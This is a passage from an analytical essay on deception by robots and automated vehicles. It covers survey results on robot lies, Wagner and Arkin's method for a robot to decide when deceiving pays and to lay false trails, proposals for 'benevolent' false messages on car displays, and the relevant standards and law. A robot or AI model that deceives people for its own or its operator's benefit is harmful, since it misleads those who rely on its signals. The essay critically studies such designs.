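A delivery robot is a less clear case because it needs cameras to find its way. A pedestrian who notices the lens correctly concludes that the robot can see, but may also assume that it uses the pictures only for steering. If the company also kept the footage to study shoppers, the robot's parcels and livery would still correctly show that it makes deliveries, but they would give an incomplete idea of its purpose. On Danaher's definition, this counts as deception only if people normally expect a delivery robot not to record them for such research, and no survey here establishes what they expect.

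People are more likely to expect a security robot to record them, because it is there for surveillance. But they could still be wrong about whether anyone is watching live. Someone who feels threatened might move closer to the robot, believing that a guard will see them and send help, when the robot only stores the images for later.

Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from humans. A recording lamp would do part of this if it drew power from the same circuit as the camera, so that the camera couldn't run with the lamp off. A shutter that covered the lens would be better, because people can understand it without learning what a signal means. But neither would reveal a second camera elsewhere on the robot.

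### How people judge the three kinds

Rosero and colleagues tested whether ordinary people share these distinctions. They recruited 507 people online and gave each person a short story about one of Danaher's three kinds of deception. They analysed the answers of the 498 people who remained after screening.

In the story about the outside world, a home-care robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home, and the robot says soon, although he died about three years earlier. In the story about a hidden ability, Alex stays in a rented house where a robot housekeeper cleans every day and records video without Alex's knowledge. In the story about a capacity the robot lacks, a robot in a home goods shop helps Anita, a worker there, carry a couch and says it will be really sore tomorrow. Anita tells it to stop and asks a colleague to help instead.

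Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether its behaviour was deceptive.

| | Lie about the husband | Hidden recording | False soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 169 | 161 | 166 |
| Average approval | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
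| Called it deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Not sure | 22% | 20% | 23% |

People found the lie to Maria roughly as deceptive as the false soreness, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the false soreness. They evidently don't think deceiving someone is always wrong. Opinions of the lie varied widely, though, and many people strongly disapproved of it even though the average was mildly positive.

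Rosero and colleagues asked participants how they would justify what the robot did. For the lie to Maria, 98 people gave one of the expected reasons, with 64 mentioning preventing harm and 34 mentioning sparing her feelings. Only 38 gave an expected reason for the hidden recording, suggesting that it might protect the house from robbers, which the story had mentioned, or check the quality of the cleaning. Another 58 said that nothing could justify the recording. For the false soreness, 44 people pointed to bonding with co-workers, while 38 saw no justification.

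About 80% of participants who read about the recording named somebody besides the robot as deceptive, and 111 people named the owner or manager of the house. In each of the other two stories, about a quarter or fewer blamed anyone else, though many readers of those stories remarked that someone had programmed the robot. Rosero and colleagues connect this to research by Gratch and Fast (2022), who found that students blamed a previously programmed agent less for harsh feedback than an avatar they thought a person was controlling live. A company might escape some blame by using a machine to mislead people.

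The results support Danaher's view that hidden abilities are the worst case, but only weakly, because each kind of deception appeared in just one story and the stories differed in many other ways. The lie comforted a sick woman, the false soreness gave somebody extra work, and the recording invaded a guest's privacy. People might dislike being filmed in a rented house just as much if a notice on the door announced it. Only 97 of the 161 readers explicitly identified the recording as the behaviour they were judging. The cleaning robot also made no misleading gesture, so the study measured reactions to undisclosed filming rather than to the averted eyes.

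Although 92 of 166 people called the false soreness deceptive, this may not count against Danaher. The story had told them that the robot couldn't have feelings, whereas his argument is about people in Anita's position, who have only the robot's complaints to go by. The researchers had expected more uncertainty here than in the other stories, to match the disagreement among philosophers, but didn't find it.

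### When deception pays

Wagner and Arkin wanted software that would let a robot recognise when a false signal would be useful. In their example, attackers are about to overrun a military base, and a valuable robot there must hide. It may be able to lay a false trail.

The software draws up a table of what each side gains or loses from every combination of actions. It then checks whether the robot's outcome depends heavily on what the other party does (dependence) and whether what is good for one is bad for the other (conflict). The hiding robot meets both conditions, because its safety depends on where the soldier searches and it loses if the soldier finds it. If the other party's choice made no difference to the robot, the robot would gain nothing by influencing it. Wagner and Arkin reason that if both wanted the same outcome, both would benefit from the truth.

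Whoever sets the thresholds for the two conditions decides how readily the robot deceives. With the values Wagner and Arkin chose, the robot would deceive in a purely competitive game but not in a cooperative one. The game of chicken is borderline, depending on how much a player can gain by taking the risk. Millard-Ball used this game to describe pedestrians and automated cars, so a car programmed to give enough weight to saving time might meet the conditions for deceiving a pedestrian.

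In 1,000 randomly generated situations, 191 met both conditions, and simulated robots that deceived in those situations did better on average than robots that never deceived. So when Wagner and Arkin write that a situation "warrants" deception, they mean that deceiving is likely to benefit the robot. Their method doesn't account for whether the other party deserves the truth or how badly the lie might hurt them.

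Once the robot has decided to deceive, it works out which false signal would change the other party's choice. To do this, it needs a model of what the other party can perceive, since tracks on the floor won't fool a seeker without a camera. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek with three corridors, the hider succeeded 78% of the time when it had no information about the seeker's sensors and 95% of the time when it had information about all three types of sensor.

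Wagner and Arkin then ran 20 trials with two small wheeled robots. Coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places. Each robot first made ten trips to every hiding place to learn which markers usually fell on the way. The hider then drove towards one place, knocked over the markers associated with it, and turned off to hide somewhere else. This is a longer version of the feint in deceptive motion, and the fallen markers remain as false evidence.

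The seeker went to the wrong place in 15 of the 20 trials. This total is only weak evidence that the false trails worked, because a seeker choosing at random among three places would be wrong about 13 times on average, and at least 15 times in about 30% of such experiments. The 13 trials in which the false trail came out as planned are stronger evidence, because the seeker went the wrong way in all of them, which would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time. In the other seven trials, the hider knocked over the wrong combination of markers, and the seeker found it in five.

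Both players were robots, and the seeker could not suspect a trick. The trials therefore show that a machine can plan and carry out a deception, but not how often it would fool a person. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that others could misuse such techniques, and urge professional societies to discuss, before the robots exist, what rules should constrain their designers.

### False messages meant to make people safer

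Wagner and Arkin's reasoning implies that an operator has no reason to deceive a pedestrian about safety, because both want to avoid a collision. Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) dispute this in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*. They define benevolent deception as deliberately giving someone a false belief, mainly to benefit that person or both parties. People may respond to the truth in a way that leaves everyone worse off, and a false message might then lead them to a safer choice.

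The study by Liu and colleagues concerns a human driver who wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming automated car. They used 484 left-turn encounters between ordinary vehicles, taken from aerial video of a junction in Shanghai, to estimate how drivers weigh the acceleration that going or yielding would require. The resulting model correctly predicted both drivers' initial intentions in 83.3% of cases. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the oncoming car had a display and the turning driver believed it.

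A false message made 40 of the 484 modelled encounters (8.3%) safer. In 28 of these, the automated car signalled that it would yield and then went first. This works only if the driver still prefers to wait after seeing the message. The driver expects the automated car to slow down and take longer to clear the junction, so they brake harder to pass behind it, which widens the gap between them. In the other 12, the automated car signalled that it would go first and then yielded, so the driver sped up to get across ahead of it.

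The gains were small. Liu and colleagues measured safety by the time between the two vehicles passing the point where their paths cross. Among encounters with a gap of less than three seconds, the average gap rose from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds when the automated car went first, and from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds when the driver did. A car moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels less than a metre in the 0.11 seconds gained when the automated car went first.

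However, a driver who believes the oncoming car is yielding may turn into the path of a car that isn't going to stop. Liu and colleagues insist that unsuccessful deception must never happen, but their model is wrong in one encounter in six. If it were wrong as often in the 28 cases with a false yielding message, about five drivers might not behave as planned.

They also tested the idea with people in a driving simulator. Ye and colleagues write that participants turned left in front of an automated car that had no display, a truthful display or a display that was sometimes false. The researchers warned only one of two groups that the display might give false information. Liu and colleagues report that the results confirmed the model's conclusion, but that the display made encounters less efficient when participants had little trust in it. The two papers share an author, so the account by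 Ye and colleagues is not independent support.

The finding about trust is a serious problem for any policy of benevolent deception, because the policy works best while drivers don't know about it. If regulators openly allowed false safety messages, or journalists found out about them, every driver would be in the same position as the group the researchers warned. To keep the policy working well, an operator would have to hide it from the drivers it was supposed to help, so they could hardly agree to it.

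False messages would also make honest ones harder to trust. In the earlier example of a yielding light, 4 of 592 lit displays were wrong because of errors. If operators also showed a false yielding message in 28 of every 484 encounters, the rate in the Shanghai data, they would add about 58 false messages per 1,000 encounters, and nearly one lit display in ten would be wrong. This is only a rough estimate, because the example concerned pedestrians and the Shanghai data concern drivers.

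People other than the driver may also see the message, but the model includes only the two vehicles. A pedestrian waiting at the same junction can't know that a yielding light is meant to make a driver brake. In a study by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, about a third of participants walked onto the road when a yielding light came on by mistake, and the light would look the same to a pedestrian if the car showed it on purpose. In the 12 cases where a false message made the driver speed up, the driver would be turning faster into a side road that somebody might be crossing.

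Defenders can reply that we accept some benevolent lies in other settings. Esposito and colleagues mention placebos, and rescuers who play down a victim's injuries to keep them calm. Participants in the study by Rosero and colleagues approved, on average, of the lie to Maria. Danaher cites evidence that people judge robots more by the results of their actions than they judge other people, although it comes from made-up dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. But Maria's robot was talking to a known person, and nobody else was likely to act on what it said, whereas everyone on the street can see a car's display.

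A false message is easier to justify in an emergency. Suppose an automated car has stopped for a pedestrian when its sensors detect a van speeding up in the next lane. The car could flash a false message that it is about to drive off, which might stop the pedestrian from stepping out. If the message fails, the pedestrian is no worse off, and if it works when the van would have stopped anyway, they lose a few seconds. A false "I am stopping" message is more dangerous because it could lead someone to step in front of a moving car. Even in the emergency, though, the car could sound its horn, which would warn of the danger about as quickly without deceiving the pedestrian.

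As a compromise, Esposito and colleagues propose letting social robots lie while showing apparently involuntary signs of lying, such as nervous movements, so that the deception stays partly transparent. They suggest testing this in a problem-solving game with students but haven't yet done so. The signs would themselves be a pretence, since the robot isn't nervous. On a road, they would help only people who were watching closely, and the car's movement already warns those people.

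### Overstating how certain a car is to stop

A display can mislead without being wholly false. Suppose a car's software estimates a 99% chance that it will stop for a pedestrian, and the display shows that it is stopping. Some overstatement is unavoidable with a light that can only be on or off. An operator might also defend the overstatement as kind, because showing the doubt could leave people hesitating at the kerb.

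Overstating the car's certainty helps very few of the people whose behaviour it changes. The pedestrian in the earlier crossing game steps out only if the chance of the car not stopping is below about 1 in 10,000. If the chance is actually 1 in 100, a display that hides the doubt gets them to take a risk they would have refused. Someone willing to cross at 1 in 100 would have crossed anyway, so the overstatement doesn't change what they do.

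Overstatement could help people who distrust displays more than they should. If a pedestrian always assumed that a car was less certain than its display indicated, an exaggerated message might leave them with roughly the right belief. Under the definition based only on effect, this wouldn't be deception. But everyone nearby sees the same display, so the message could mislead someone who takes it at face value.

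An operator can avoid most of this by choosing a strict threshold, so that the light comes on only when cautious pedestrians would accept the remaining risk. The operator can also make the message true, because the message is about the car's own next action, whereas a doctor who gives a patient false hope can't change the illness. If the software estimates a 99% chance that the car will stop, the car can brake earlier and keep the light off until it is committed to stopping. On ice the estimate may never be high enough, and the light should then stay off, even though some people will take an unlit display to mean that the car won't yield.

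## What standards and law require

An operator who keeps a yielding light off on an icy road does so by choice, unless a rule requires it. A regulation binds the companies it covers. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. In the European Union, however, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows an officially recognised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Technical reports and ethical guides are only advisory.

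### The colour and form of a signal

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, gives each colour of indicator lamp a meaning. Red is for a dangerous condition, yellow for an abnormal one and green for a normal one. Blue means the operator must act, and white is neutral. IEC 60073 sets out the general principles behind such codes. An inspector can easily check compliance by putting the machine into each condition and looking at the lamp.

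These codes are meant for people who work with the machine. A green lamp on a factory robot may mean that the robot is running normally, which could be when its arm is moving fastest. A visitor who knows green from traffic lights might take the lamp as permission to walk past. The visitor would then be in danger, even though the lamp showed the robot's state correctly and met the standard.

In 2018, ISO published ISO/TR 23049, a technical report on visual communication from automated vehicles to other road users. De Winter and Dodou cite it as guidance against telling pedestrians what to do. A car that displays "WALK" goes against this advice but doesn't breach the report, because technical reports contain no requirements.

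The rules for ordinary vehicle lamps are binding in countries that apply them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN has been amending its lighting rules to let an automated driving system operate the hazard lights and to add requirements for how the indicators flash while the system is driving. People already know these signals from other cars. The draft rules for marker lamps also fix a lamp's colour, brightness and position, which a laboratory can measure without involving pedestrians.

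### A duty to announce planned actions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, comes closer to requiring machines to announce what they will do. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies in every member state from 20 January 2027. One of its ergonomic requirements covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to respond appropriately to people, whether through words, gestures, facial expressions or movement, and to communicate its planned actions comprehensibly to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why".

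Most of the people around a delivery robot are not "operators", a term that covers only those who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A technician who lifts a fallen robot back onto its wheels is an operator, but a pedestrian in its path is an "exposed person", meaning anyone wholly or partly in a zone where the machine puts their health or safety at risk. The duty to respond appropriately refers to "people", which could include pedestrians, but this is uncertain because the duty appears in a list of ways to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress.

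It is also unclear which machines count as self-evolving, since the Regulation doesn't define the term. A robot that keeps learning while it works on the street presumably qualifies. Lawyers could argue either way about a robot that learned to recognise pedestrians during development and whose software hasn't changed since.

People in a machine's danger zone have a right to some warnings. Before the machine starts, its operator must be able to make sure from the controls that nobody is in danger, or the control system must prevent it from starting while somebody is. If neither is possible, the machine must give an audible or visible warning, and the people exposed must have time to leave or to stop it from starting. An assessor can test whether the warning gives them enough time. If the danger zone extends two metres from the machine, and a person takes a second to react and then walks away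 at one metre per second, the warning must come at least three seconds before the machine moves. But three seconds are enough only if people realise that the sound means they should move.

The 2006 directive already requires warning devices to be unambiguous and easy to perceive. It also requires remote-controlled machinery that could hit or crush people to signal its movements or protect them in some other way. A manufacturer of a remotely driven robot could therefore leave out the signal and fit a sensor that stops the robot in time.

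That fits the order of priorities in the new Regulation, which doesn't let manufacturers use a warning sound to make up for poor brakes. They must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, then add protection against the risks that remain, and finally inform users about any that are left.

Another clause could help bystanders more than the one on planned actions. It requires control systems to be designed so that "reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation" don't lead to hazardous situations, and it isn't limited to operators' errors. If a manufacturer's own trials show that people take a robot's flashing lamp as an invitation to cross in front of it, the manufacturer could hardly claim that the error was unforeseeable. This reading is plausible, but if a manufacturer never runs such trials, there may be less evidence that it could have foreseen the error.

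Manufacturers usually assess their own compliance, but a European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that need an outside assessment, including safety components whose safety functions depend on self-evolving machine learning. A warning lamp controlled by such software might qualify, because the Regulation defines a safety function as one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The assessor would still have to decide what "comprehensible" means, since the requirement includes no test or pass mark.

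The Regulation also has large gaps. It excludes motor vehicles that come under EU vehicle approval, machines designed specially for the police or the military, and many household appliances, probably including most robot vacuum cleaners. Exhibitors may show a machine that doesn't comply if a visible sign makes this clear. They don't have to disclose on the sign that a hidden person is operating the machine, as Tesla's employees did at the company's 2024 party in California.

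Two ISO standards deal specifically with robots. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, so it mainly concerns people at work. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, comes closer to a bystander's problem because it treats people's lack of awareness of a robot as a hazard. But people can notice a robot without knowing which way it will turn. Neither standard was written for pavement delivery robots.

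### Other road users in the UN rules

Cars come under separate rules. In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved two texts with different legal force. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before they go on sale and recognise each other's approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. A notification from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month objection period on 30 July. The regulation will take effect when that period ends unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it can't apply before late January 2027. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026) reported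 that the new rules were expected to come into force within a month, which doesn't fit this timetable.

The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also serves countries such as the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it into national law, and must notify the UN if it decides it can't. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't add the text to its own regulations. China told the UN working party that its national rules build on the draft and add more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

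Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft of the second text, which requires that the automated driving system not cause a collision and that it detect and respond to whatever is relevant to its driving. The manufacturer has to show this in a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements. According to the European Union, its rules for fully automated vehicles similarly require documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users.

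Under the draft, when a user tries to turn on automated driving, the system must immediately indicate whether the attempt succeeded. The draft has no equivalent requirement to tell a pedestrian whether the car will stop. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 the group that drafted the rules listed external human-machine interfaces among the topics that the original texts don't address. The group's parent body was seeking a three-year extension of its mandate to deal with such topics.

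The group had already considered signals to other road users. It thought existing lamps might be suitable for showing that a car was beginning an automatic fallback manoeuvre, which ends with the car in a safer state, such as parked at the roadside. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group recommended common rules for status lights on cars that have them, noted that other means might also meet safety needs, and wanted to keep monitoring research on how people and automated vehicles interact.

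The group has gone into more detail about how cars should respond to people. Under its draft guidance, an automated driving system should be able to detect and respond to instructions from police and other road-safety officials. Instructions to pull over, give way or avoid a particular road may come through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. The manufacturer can also meet this duty by having a remote worker step in or by letting the official drive.

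A careful manufacturer could still use the safety case to deal with misleading displays. If a yielding light encourages people to step in front of a moving car, the case should address that risk to other road users. Deciding what counts as evidence is harder. The draft guidance advises manufacturers to test the system with typical users, not only engineers, and to cover a broad range of real-world behaviour by other road users. A manufacturer could cover that range with dummies and hired pedestrians crossing in many ways, without asking anyone what they thought the car would do.

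This guidance is meant to help people interpret the rules and adds no obligations. It is unlikely to be adopted before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

Regulators may eventually learn more from the monitoring rules than from the tests. Manufacturers will have to record data on how the system performs, and investigate and report safety-relevant events. If the records included the state of any external display, regulators could count how often a car signalled that it was yielding and then drove on. They could then compare displays that people had relied on in traffic.

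### Principles and standards against misleading people

The texts that deal most directly with deception have the least legal force. In 2010 a group convened by Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council drew up five principles for people who design and use robots. Under the fourth, robots are manufactured artefacts that "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and people should be able to tell that they are machines.

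The principle prohibits only deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users. Painted eyes on a delivery robot would probably not breach it, because passers-by can see that the robot is a machine even if they think it can see them. The principle also includes no test for deciding whether a design breaches it, and nobody enforces it.

Designers use BS 8611, a British Standards guide to the ethical design of robots, to carry out an ethical risk assessment, which covers harms such as deception or loss of privacy as well as physical hazards. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes such an assessment for RoboTED, a fictional internet-connected teddy bear with working cameras for eyes. The physical hazards were overheating batteries and tripping over the toy. The psychological hazards included a child believing that the bear cared about them, and children and parents trusting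 it too much.

One recommendation from that assessment was to fit a data recorder. An auditor can check whether a company carried out the assessment and acted on it. But a design team can do the whole assessment in a meeting room, so the list of likely false beliefs depends on what the team thinks of.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard published in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022), sets levels of transparency that someone can check. According to Winfield and colleagues, who worked on the standard, the draft defines transparency as an honest transfer of information from a system or its designers to an affected person. The information must concern the causes of the system's actions and be in a form meaningful to that person. False or deceptive information doesn't count.

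The draft sets separate levels, from 0 to 5, for five groups: users; the general public and bystanders; safety certifiers; accident investigators; and lawyers and expert witnesses. For each level, an assessor decides whether the required feature is demonstrably present. This makes the standard testable, but the assessor tests the machine and its documents. If the standard requires a warning lamp, a robot that has one can pass without evidence that anybody understands it.

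A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. For users, level 1 requires only a manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances. A delivery company could therefore write such a manual for its staff, do nothing for pedestrians and still comply. Winfield and colleagues recognise this problem. They consider it misleading to say only that a system complies, and want companies to report a level for each group.

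### A delivery robot, level by level

Suppose a knee-high robot carries meals along a busy pavement. It has painted eyes at the front, cameras on all sides and a lamp that turns green when it is about to move. Software steers it except at road crossings, where a remote worker takes over. At level 0 for bystanders, its makers do not have to give bystanders any information.

Level 1 follows a proposal known as the Turing Red Flag law. People should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and it should identify itself at the start of any interaction. A box-shaped robot on six wheels easily meets the first requirement. To meet the second, it could announce "delivery robot" when someone comes close. One of Winfield and colleagues' worked examples, a hospital cleaning robot, also uses lights and sounds at this level to show what it is doing.

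A robot can meet the level 1 requirement with an announcement that may not reach the person who needs it. RoboTED qualifies by announcing that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes from sleep. If the delivery robot did the same, the restaurant staff would hear it, but a pedestrian who met the robot three streets away would not.

Level 2 adds information about data. The cleaning robot has physical cues showing where its sensors are, and its makers publish what data it stores and why. The delivery robot could have a coloured ring around each working camera and a web address on its side. The rings would also help correct the impression made by the painted eyes, if people knew what the rings meant. Few pedestrians would look up the web page before walking past, but it could help someone who wanted to complain later.

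| Bystander level | What the delivery robot could do | What a pedestrian might still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | What it is, what it records and what it will do |
| 1 | Look like a robot and announce itself as one | Whether it has seen them, and what its green lamp means |
| 2 | Mark its cameras and publish what data it keeps | Whether a person is watching, and whether it will stop |

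According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the published standard has five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. Winfield and colleagues write that, for bystanders, the levels above the first add warnings and information about recorded data. These additions do more to protect bystanders' privacy than to prevent them from being run over.

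The draft levels for users would be more useful to a pedestrian in some ways. At level 3, a user can ask why the robot has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. A pedestrian might well want to know what the robot would do if they stepped in front of it, but they wouldn't have time to ask. The robot would need to show them beforehand, through its movement or a display.

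The standard's definition of an autonomous system allows for varying amounts of human intervention, so the delivery robot counts as one even if a remote worker sometimes drives it. Its announcement at the crossing, "I am a robot", is still true, but a pedestrian who hears it may conclude that nobody is watching through the cameras. The announcement alone appears to satisfy the basic rule at level 1, but the drafters' demand for honest information seems to require an additional message in this case.

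Winfield and colleagues also acknowledge that transparency can lead to overconfidence, citing research in which people given explanations of a model's decisions trusted the model too much. People might trust a robot that explains itself well more than its sensors justify, just as they can with a robot that has a fluent voice.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that those people are informed that they are interacting with an AI system. The information must be clear, and people must get it no later than the first interaction. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026.

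Companies don't have to provide the information if it is obvious, given the circumstances, to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This exception probably covers a delivery robot on wheels. A voice on a help point could need a notice, since callers may think a person is speaking.

An ordinary-looking self-driving car is a harder case. Few people in the study by Harkin and colleagues identified the seemingly driverless car as automated, but a lawyer for the carmaker could reply that an observant person would have noticed the empty seat. At level 3, somebody may be in the seat, so even an observant pedestrian could wrongly think that person is driving. But it is doubtful that a car "interacts directly" with everyone it drives past, and the duty applies only if it does.

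The duty also protects only people who mistake a machine for a person. A visitor who talks freely in front of a home robot, unaware that a remote worker is watching, has made the opposite mistake, and telling them that the robot uses AI could reinforce it. Article 50 also does not require a machine to disclose what it can detect or what it is about to do.

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, or are meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A robotaxi company that deliberately used a false yielding light might break this rule if pedestrians were likely to be hurt. A lamp that misleads people by accident would not, because the technique has to be purposeful.

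### A test of what bystanders believe

None of these requirements makes a company measure what bystanders come to believe about its machine. Some would give a regulator a reason to ask for this measurement, including the UN safety case, the Machinery Regulation's clause on foreseeable errors and IEEE's requirement for meaningful information. The regulator would then have to decide how to measure those beliefs.

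Designers of safety signs already have a standard method, ISO 9186, for testing whether people understand a graphical symbol. Participants see the symbol, learn where they would come across it and write down what they think it means. Judges then sort the answers into categories such as correct and wrong. To pass under the American standard ANSI Z535.3, a safety symbol needs at least 85% correct answers and no more than 5% "critical confusions", which are misunderstandings that could put someone in danger, such as taking a prohibition for permission.

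A similar test for the delivery robot would need moving scenes, because people judge a lamp together with the robot's motion. Testers could recruit people who had never read about the robot, including older people, people with impaired vision and some who don't speak the local language. Each person would watch the robot approach from a pedestrian's position. The scene would stop at the moment when they had to decide whether to step forward, and the tester would ask open questions:

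- What is the robot about to do?
- Has it noticed you, and how can you tell?
- Who is the green lamp for?
- Is anybody controlling it or watching through it?

The testers would compare the answers with the facts. They would repeat the test with other people who saw the same movement without the lamp or the painted eyes. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a false belief came from the lamp, the eyes or the movement. Some scenes should show a correct lamp signal meant for someone else, because people can understand what a signal means and still mistakenly think it is meant for them.

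Sample size matters because dangerous misunderstandings may be uncommon. ANSI's procedure calls for at least 50 people. If one person in ten would dangerously misread the robot's lamp, the lamp would still have about an 11% chance of passing, with no more than two of the 50 misreading it. Even if none of the 50 dangerously misread it, the true rate could plausibly be nearly 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers would need 299 people and no dangerous answers. A test that size could be a heavy expense for a start-up with ten robots, though a company with thousands could afford it.

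A high pass mark could also favor the wrong design. If a regulator applied an 85% mark to the virtual-reality experiment that de Winter helped run, only "WALK" would pass, although the answers there measured whether people felt safe, not whether they understood the message. ISO advises against instructions like "WALK". The test would therefore have to count "the whole road is clear" as a dangerous answer, even from someone who had read the word correctly.

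Correct answers on a questionnaire don't guarantee careful behaviour. Participants in the Leeds experiment knew what the light meant, and many still followed it when it was wrong. A second stage of testing, in a simulator, could show people the signal working correctly many times before it failed or appeared for somebody else. The regulator would then compare how many people stepped out with how many did so for a machine without the signal. This would cost more than a questionnaire, so the regulator might reserve it for signals on fast or heavy machines.

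### Could fixed rules preserve poor designs?

Regulators who fix a signal's form early may choose the wrong one. If they had required a pulsing light band on every automated car because many researchers were using one, carmakers would have had little reason to develop anything better, even after experiments found that people had to learn what the light meant and often overlooked it on real streets. China's draft ban on text and expressive faces in vehicle lamps carries a similar risk, since people learned text faster than the other displays. The ban might also prevent many misleading instructions.

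The opposite risk is that every company invents its own signals. People can use brake lamps and turn indicators without thinking partly because the rules have kept them much the same for decades. A new indicator, however clever, would probably be worse than the familiar one if it worked differently on each make of car.

Regulators could let a company use any display that passes a comprehension test, instead of prescribing the design, much as the UN rules let it choose how to make its safety case. Companies could then improve their displays, but their signals might conflict. One company's red light might mean "I am stopping" and another's "you should stop". Both could pass when tested separately, but a pedestrian who had learned one would misread the other.

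Regulators could therefore fix the meaning and basic appearance of the few signals that people most need to recognise, and require a test before anyone adds another. Review dates would help them correct mistakes. Under the Machinery Regulation, the European Commission must evaluate the regulation's safety requirements by 20 July 2028 and every four years after that, and propose changes where appropriate.

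Revising a rule won't change the machines already on the street, though. A car can stay in use for more than a decade, so a lamp given a new meaning in 2035 would still have the old meaning on thousands of older cars. It would be safer to introduce a new signal and let the old one disappear as the cars that use it are retired.
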